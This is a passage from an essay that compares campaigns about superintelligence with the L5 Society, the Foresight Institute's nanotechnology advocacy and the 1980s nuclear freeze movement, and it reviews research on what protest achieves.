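Neither Wood nor MacAskill asks people to agree on an ideal society. MacAskill would aim first for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible and people reflect carefully before making major decisions. Wood says in Transpolitica's *Measuring flourishing* that agreement on a single measure of flourishing is "unrealistic and unnecessary". He wants developers to state openly how a project affects health, freedom, creativity and other goods, and wants governments to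 update the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights for new technologies.

The Declaration is a good precedent for this kind of campaign. Its drafters, who came from very different religious and political traditions, agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on why people have them. Singularity activists could similarly agree to oppose extinction, tyranny and forced changes to anyone's mind. But the Declaration had no courts to enforce it, so governments could endorse principles they did not intend to follow.

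Disagreement returns when two goods conflict. Wood imagines a government that puts a drug in the water supply to make its citizens docile, which ends the strikes and makes the economy boom. He also proposes replacing gross domestic product with an index of human and social flourishing. Such an index might give the drugged society 9 out of 10 for prosperity and 2 for independence of mind, and the undrugged one 5 and 8. The drugged society would then score higher if prosperity had more than 60 per cent of the weight. Whoever sets the weights decides which society ranks higher, so an index brings back the dispute that Wood hoped to leave open. A right not to be drugged would settle this case more reliably.

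Trade can resolve some conflicts. For example, a group that cares mostly about nature on Earth and a group that wants to settle distant galaxies could each have nearly everything they want. Trade does little for people who object to something wherever it happens, such as someone who thinks it is wrong to create machine minds at all. People who are certain that only one outcome is acceptable may also refuse any procedure that could lead to a different one.

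Procedures favour some outcomes too. If digital minds had one vote each, a company could run nine billion copies of one mind and outvote all 8.2 billion people now alive. If digital minds had no vote and turned out to be conscious, humans could exploit them without their consent. A rule that is fair to both humans and digital minds must assume which minds matter and whether copies count separately, and people disagree about those questions as much as they do about utopia.

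Agreement on procedure is therefore enough to start a campaign but not to finish one. It can hold a coalition together while decisions are still reversible, because members who lose a vote can try again. Keeping decisions reversible requires someone to stop developers from building superintelligence first, since careful reflection takes years and the most impatient company may need only months. A movement campaigning for an open choice about the future has to hold superintelligence back at least until people have had a chance to choose.

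## Space settlement, nanotechnology and the nuclear freeze compared

Nobody yet knows whether singularity activism will succeed, so its history cannot show which methods work. Three older American movements campaigned over technologies that could greatly change the future, for better or worse, and enough time has passed to judge those campaigns. The L5 Society wanted colonies in space, the Foresight Institute wanted machines that build things atom by atom, and the nuclear freeze campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear weapons. Eric Drexler, whose predictions helped set the deadline in Yudkowsky's first plan, was active in both the L5 Society and the Foresight Institute.

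### The L5 Society, 1975 to 1987

In 1969 the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill asked how large a habitat people could build in space with existing technology. He calculated that it could be tens of miles long. It would spin to imitate gravity, and its builders would use material from the Moon or asteroids, which is much easier to lift than material from Earth. The colonists would earn their living by building satellites that collect solar power and beam it to Earth.

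O'Neill published the idea in *Physics Today* in September 1974. Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small electronics firm in Tucson, Arizona, read it and incorporated the L5 Society in August 1975. L5 is a point on the Moon's orbit where an object can stay without burning fuel. The Society's stated long-range goal was to disband "in a mass meeting at L5".

It had 126 members that November and about 9,500 in 1984, according to Michaud's *Reaching for the High Frontier* (1986). Members included environmentalists, libertarians, science-fiction readers and veterans of the anti-war movement. Carolyn Henson complained of "space groupies", some of whom arrived at the office with everything they owned.

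Many members of the L5 Society expected to live in space themselves (Brandt-Erichsen, 1994, *Brief History of the L5 Society*). Officials had encouraged them. In 1976 NASA's head of space flight said that a colony of 10,000 people would be "very straightforward" by 1990 with enough public support. A NASA study the next year found that work could start in 1985 and that three solar power satellites could be in service by 1992. It assumed that the Space Shuttle would be cheap and fly 60 times a year. The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year, and its 135 missions took 30 years, compared with little more than two at the assumed rate.

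The Society's best-known victory was over the Moon Treaty, which the United Nations adopted in December 1979. The treaty declared the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind", which diplomats from poorer countries took to mean that everyone owned them jointly. L5 members feared that companies would not invest in space mining if they had to share the proceeds, and that the treaty would let inspectors search people's homes in space without a warrant. Keith Henson compared the treaty to fish setting the terms on which amphibians could settle the land.

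Some of the Society's board thought the treaty could not be stopped, and one member supported it. The majority hired Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who was already lobbying against similar rules for mining the seabed. He told Carolyn Henson that about $100,000 would be enough to defeat the treaty, and it took less. *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House* reports that in September 1979 Ratiner warned a House subcommittee against signing. He also trained volunteers, including Drexler, to brief congressional staff. In November Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the two leading members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, urged the State Department not to sign.

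Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* reported that aerospace companies had taken out advertisements against the treaty and that President Carter had ordered a review. By July 1980 the State Department's legal adviser had conceded that the United States had no chance of signing before 1981, according to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980). Ronald Reagan, who took office in January 1981, opposed the treaty, and the United States has never signed it. The Senate never voted on the treaty, although some accounts credit the Society with defeating it there.

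Historians give the Society only part of the credit. Michaud thinks that members of Congress cared mainly about mining the seabed and did not want to set a precedent on the Moon. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy, calls technology companies the Society's most important allies and attributes the senators' letter to pressure from aerospace firms. Thomas Heppenheimer, who wrote a popular book on space colonies, said that L5 was "the tail on a very large dog". The treaty also had hardly any organised supporters. Ratiner still found the Society useful, because he could say that he spoke for citizens acting on principle rather than for companies' interests.

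The Society's second campaign, for solar power satellites in 1980, is a good comparison because it used the same lobbyist and many of the same volunteers. After the Department of Energy had spent about $25 million studying the satellites, the Carter administration left the next $5.5 million out of its budget. The Society asked 500 to 700 volunteers to telephone other members, who then called or wrote to Washington. One Senate aide said his phone rang about it for a week, and his senator changed his vote. Two congressional committees approved the money, but a House subcommittee refused it, and the programme ended.

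The Society helped stop a treaty but could not obtain a very small sum for the satellite technology its whole plan depended on. This was partly because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block it, while a spending proposal has to survive every committee that handles it. The satellites also had determined critics. Michaud adds that people are easier to organise against a threat to their hopes than for something as distant as living in space.

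Defeating the treaty did not bring colonies any closer. American companies remained free to mine the Moon, but none has done so in more than 40 years, because the cost of getting there was a much bigger obstacle than the law. After 1980 the Society turned to nearer-term goals, such as a space station, and in 1987 it merged with the more conventional National Space Institute.

### The Foresight Institute and the money for nanotechnology

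Drexler had been O'Neill's research assistant before he turned to nanotechnology. In 1981 he argued that scientists could design proteins that worked as tiny machines, use those to build better machines, and eventually put atoms together to an exact specification. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he called the better machines assemblers. They could make almost any object, including copies of themselves. In one of his examples, a machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds. In ten hours the population doubles 36 times, so one machine becomes about 68 billion. Because of this growth, he expected assemblers to make goods cheap, but he also feared a machine that escaped and kept copying itself.

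Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson, who had lobbied together against the Moon Treaty, co-founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to promote nanotechnology and prepare people for its dangers. Many of the Institute's supporters came from the space settlement movement, according to its *Archival site for L5 Society newsletters, history, images*. In safety guidelines published in 2000, the Institute said that self-copying machines should be unable to copy themselves in the natural environment, though nobody has yet built a machine to which that rule would apply.

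President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and by 2004 federal agencies were giving researchers almost $1 billion a year, according to *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005). President Bush signed a law in December 2003 that made the programme permanent, so some writers date it to 2003. The programme has since spent more than $40 billion in total.

Almost none of this money went to Drexler's assemblers. The government defined nanotechnology as work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) whose size gives them new properties. A molecule measures about one nanometre, so the definition covers a lot of ordinary chemistry and materials science. Researchers adapted quickly, and the number of National Science Foundation grants with "nano" in the title rose from no more than a few dozen a year around 1990 to almost 600 in 2003.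 Patrick McCray, a historian at the University of California, Santa Barbara, noted in 2005 that the main products so far were stain-resistant trousers and better cosmetics.

Chemists led the opposition to Drexler. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that an assembler could not work because its "fingers" would be made of atoms. They would be too thick to fit into the space where a reaction happens, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of this kind, and that living cells already build proteins with molecular machines. Smalley answered that those machines work in water and can make only a limited range of materials. The New Atlantis complained that Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children, which did not show that assemblers were impossible.

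In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reported that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate molecular manufacturing might become, and suggested experiments to find out. That was a fairer verdict than Smalley's, but it came after the main decisions about funding.

McCray told the story of O'Neill and Drexler in *The Visioneers*, his 2013 book about scientists who imagine a radical future and study its engineering in detail. In an interview for *UC Santa Barbara History Professor's Book Elucidates, Celebrates 'Visioneers'* (Leachman, 2013), he said that their futures had not failed, because they had influenced later work, and he called Elon Musk in some ways a descendant of O'Neill. Times Higher Education's *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray* said that pairing the two men worked well but doubted that visioneers were a new kind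 of actor. Influence is a generous measure of success because it gives a campaigner credit for whatever comes later, even when, as Distillations magazine wrote of Drexler, he "lost control of his technological vision".

Luke Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI for Open Philanthropy, studied several young fields, chosen largely because they resembled the new field of AI risk. His *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) compared Drexler's nanotechnology with cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have just died in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Both fields had grown very slowly, and he noticed that their advocates had made similar choices. They sought popular attention before doing much technical work, and they spoke dismissively of scientists in neighboring fields. Chemists and cryobiologists resented this and worked to keep them out.

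Muehlhauser stressed that he was very unsure whether any of this had mattered, since both fields might have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. His caution was justified, because a feature shared by two failed fields can't be shown to have caused their failure unless successful fields lacked it. Drexler's publicity may also have helped attract the funding that others received. In 1992 he testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Al Gore, who was very enthusiastic, and McCray regards Drexler and his allies as the vanguard of the more conventional programmes that followed. Mihail Roco, the engineer who did most to promote the federal initiative, deliberately dropped Drexler's grander claims.

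Bioethics had a better start. Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other funders spent only $10 million to $20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s, yet it transformed medical ethics. Doctors had neglected the subject, so when courts and government commissions needed experts, they turned to the bioethicists. Drexler had to compete with chemists who already considered molecules their field. AI risk was once more like bioethics because, as Karnofsky concluded, no academic field claimed expertise in it. As AI companies built their own safety teams, outside campaigners lost some of that advantage.

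### The nuclear freeze, 1980 to 1984

Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, wrote the freeze movement's founding document, the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", in 1980. In it, she asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft meant to carry them. Forsberg wanted a demand that ordinary people could understand without learning the details of each weapon. Both countries would stop at once, and each could check on the other.

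The movement spread through churches, town meetings and local ballots. About 160 Vermont town meetings endorsed a freeze in March 1982. On 12 June, during a United Nations special session on disarmament, between 700,000 and a million people marched through New York to Central Park in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history.

| Date | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
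| November 1980 | Three state senate districts in western Massachusetts | 59% in favour |
| August 1982 | House of Representatives | Lost by 204 votes to 202 |
| Autumn 1982 | Voters in ten states | Passed in nine, with about 60% of all votes |
| May 1983 | House of Representatives | Passed by 278 votes to 149, after amendments |
| October 1983 | Senate | Set aside by 58 votes to 40 |

These victories were not binding, because the state ballots were advisory and the House resolution only urged the president to negotiate a freeze. Later in May 1983 the House voted to release money for testing the MX, a new nuclear missile, and some members voted for both measures. Polls showed that about 70 per cent of Americans supported a freeze, but support fell sharply when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union might gain an advantage. In 1984 Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president,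 endorsed the freeze and lost 49 states. The campaign shrank after that and merged with an older peace group in 1987.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union agreed to a freeze, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons kept growing until 1986. But in December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of these missiles. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

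Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the campaigns against nuclear weapons, argues that it pushed Reagan, who had been hostile to arms control, towards negotiation. He interviewed former officials, including Reagan's national security adviser Robert McFarlane, who said the White House had taken the freeze seriously as a threat to its weapons programme and to the president's re-election. In a 1998 book covering several periods of the Cold War, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also concluded that protest had helped get presidents to negotiate.

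Others credit Reagan himself or Gorbachev. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer dated the change in Reagan's policy to January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. She thought Reagan had become afraid of an accidental war after a series of crises in the autumn of 1983, and that public opinion explained little of the change. Many of Reagan's supporters argue that his military build-up forced the Soviet Union to bargain. If they are right, a freeze would have removed the pressure that produced the treaty.

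The evidence that the movement influenced arms talks is stronger for their start than for their result. Officials worried about an election have an obvious reason to open negotiations, and McFarlane's account fits this. The American movement is much harder to connect to the terms of a treaty that Reagan signed three years after the movement had faded. He had proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, before the New York march. But hundreds of thousands of Europeans had demonstrated against new American missiles in the weeks before his proposal, which suggests that protest in Europe may have mattered more than protest in the United States.

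The freeze probably also helped prompt Reagan's missile defence plan, which the movement's members hated. The journalist Frances FitzGerald argued in *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000) that Reagan announced the plan in March 1983 partly to answer the freeze, by offering the public another escape from nuclear war. Several former L5 activists supported the plan, some because they hoped it would make space travel cheaper.

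### What protest achieves

Researchers can't observe what would have happened in the 1980s without the freeze campaign, so they look for cases where chance made some protests larger than others. Andreas Madestam and colleagues studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some counties, while other counties where rain had been just as likely stayed dry. If the rainy and dry counties were otherwise alike on average, later differences between them must have come from the rallies.

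Their results appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013. Where it had been dry, the local movement was stronger afterwards, more people voted Republican in 2010, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester was associated with roughly ten additional Republican votes. This is far more than the protester's own vote, and the researchers thought the rallies had created local groups that went on to recruit and campaign.

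The figure does not apply to marches in general. At ten votes per marcher, the million people in New York would have moved ten million votes, about a sixth of those cast for the House in 1982, and nobody thinks the freeze moved that many. The Tea Party rallied in hundreds of places for a cause that one party was eager to adopt, whereas a single huge march draws people away from the districts where they vote.

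Weather is also an imperfect tool for this kind of research. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon counted almost 200 other things that researchers had linked to it, any of which might affect a study's outcome. This is a serious problem for studies of long wet seasons, but less so for a study of one rainy day 18 months before an election, because that day's rain had few other ways to change how people voted.

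Omar Wasow, also a political scientist, examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In the *American Political Science Review* in 2020, he compared similar counties and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points near nonviolent protests. He also used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, to estimate that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points. A shift at the upper end of that range would have been enough to change the result of that year's election. The size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction should worry any campaign that cannot control its most aggressive supporters.

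The most relevant evidence for campaigns about war and weapons is less encouraging. Doug McAdam and Yang Su studied protests against the Vietnam War and votes in Congress from 1965 to 1973. Large demonstrations were associated with more frequent votes on the war, but those votes were less likely to favour peace. Protests that involved violence or property damage were associated with fewer votes, a greater share of which favoured peace. The study had no source of chance variation in protests, such as rainfall, so other events in the war may explain part of the pattern. The results still suggest that getting a subject onto the agenda is easier than winning the vote, as the freeze campaigners found.

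Campaigners often quote higher success rates from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. These campaigns aimed to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or win independence, and they often succeeded when soldiers and officials stopped obeying orders. A campaign for an AI treaty would instead need governments to do more.

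Protest can therefore move votes by a few percentage points, enough to matter in a close election if the candidates disagree about the issue. No comparable study has measured protest's effect on an international treaty, because there are too few treaties to compare. Today's pause groups are also much smaller than the crowds in most of this research. Published results may make protest look more effective than it is, since journals prefer studies that find an effect.

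### The movements side by side

| | L5 Society | Foresight Institute | Nuclear freeze | Singularity activism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it sought | Colonies in space and no Moon Treaty | Molecular assemblers and safe preparation for them | A mutual halt to new nuclear weapons | A singularity that is good for humanity |
| Hasten or prevent | Hasten colonies, prevent the treaty | Hasten, with precautions | Prevent | Campaigners disagree |
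| Who could grant it | NASA and Congress | Scientists and whoever funded them | The American and Soviet governments | AI companies and several governments |
| How progress could be seen | Budgets, launches and the treaty's signatures | Working devices | Votes, treaties and numbers of weapons | Tests show what AI can do, but not reliably whether it is safe |
| What happened | No colonies, and the United States did not sign | Over $40 billion for nanotechnology, almost none for assemblers | No freeze, but a treaty in 1987 that went further for some missiles | Undecided |

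The clearest success in the table is the defeat of the Moon Treaty. Its opponents had rich allies and only needed one government not to act. Accelerationists who want Congress to pass no AI laws are in a similar position. Nuclear freeze campaigners also wanted governments to hold back, but they needed two governments to agree, and their proposal threatened an industry instead of helping one. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence have the same disadvantages and must persuade more governments.

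Three differences limit what singularity activists can learn from these cases.

The L5 Society, whose yearly budget was about a third of a million dollars, asked Congress for $5.5 million for solar power satellites because no investor would pay for them. Successful lobbying could have kept that entire field alive, whereas AI companies can fund their work without campaigners' help.

Private money also makes restraint harder. American arms manufacturers had one main customer, so Congress could end a missile program by refusing to fund it. AI companies have millions of customers and will keep developing AI unless a law prevents them. But Congress can pass such a law for American companies without a foreign government's agreement, while the freeze campaigners had no way to pressure the Soviet leadership. A national law would not bind Chinese developers, so campaigners who want a worldwide halt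 must overcome both private funding at home and their lack of influence over a foreign government.

The older movements could lose and try again. Congress did nothing in 1980 that prevents a later generation from building O'Neill's colonies. The Senate rejected the freeze in 1983, yet governments have since cut the world's stock of nuclear weapons from about 70,000 to about 12,000. This was possible because a weapon can sit unused for decades. Freeze campaigners were also trying to prevent an irreversible disaster, but it would have begun with a decision to use the weapons, and building more of them did not start a war.

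People might lose control of a superintelligence as soon as they build it. If so, a campaign that won a few years late would achieve nothing, and it could not make gradual progress the way arms control did when it eventually went beyond the freeze. A halt to development would usually be easier to reverse than a loss of control.

If a campaign to settle space succeeded, everyone could see that people were living at L5. It is harder to tell whether a campaign has prevented a disaster, because the world then looks much as it would if the danger had never existed. Suppose that superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and that a campaign may or may not have halved it. The world has a 95 per cent chance of surviving if the campaign worked and a 90 per cent chance if it did not. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should, after seeing the world survive,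 put the chance that the campaign worked at only about 51 per cent (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90)). Historians of the freeze have the same difficulty, because both the movement's admirers and Reagan's can point out that there was no nuclear war.

Campaigners can look for earlier signs, such as agreements that inspectors can verify or dangerous behaviour that developers find and correct, but they need to choose these signs carefully. A donor who judged the Foresight Institute by federal spending on nanotechnology would have thought it was succeeding after 2000, while chemists were shutting Drexler out of the field he had made famous.
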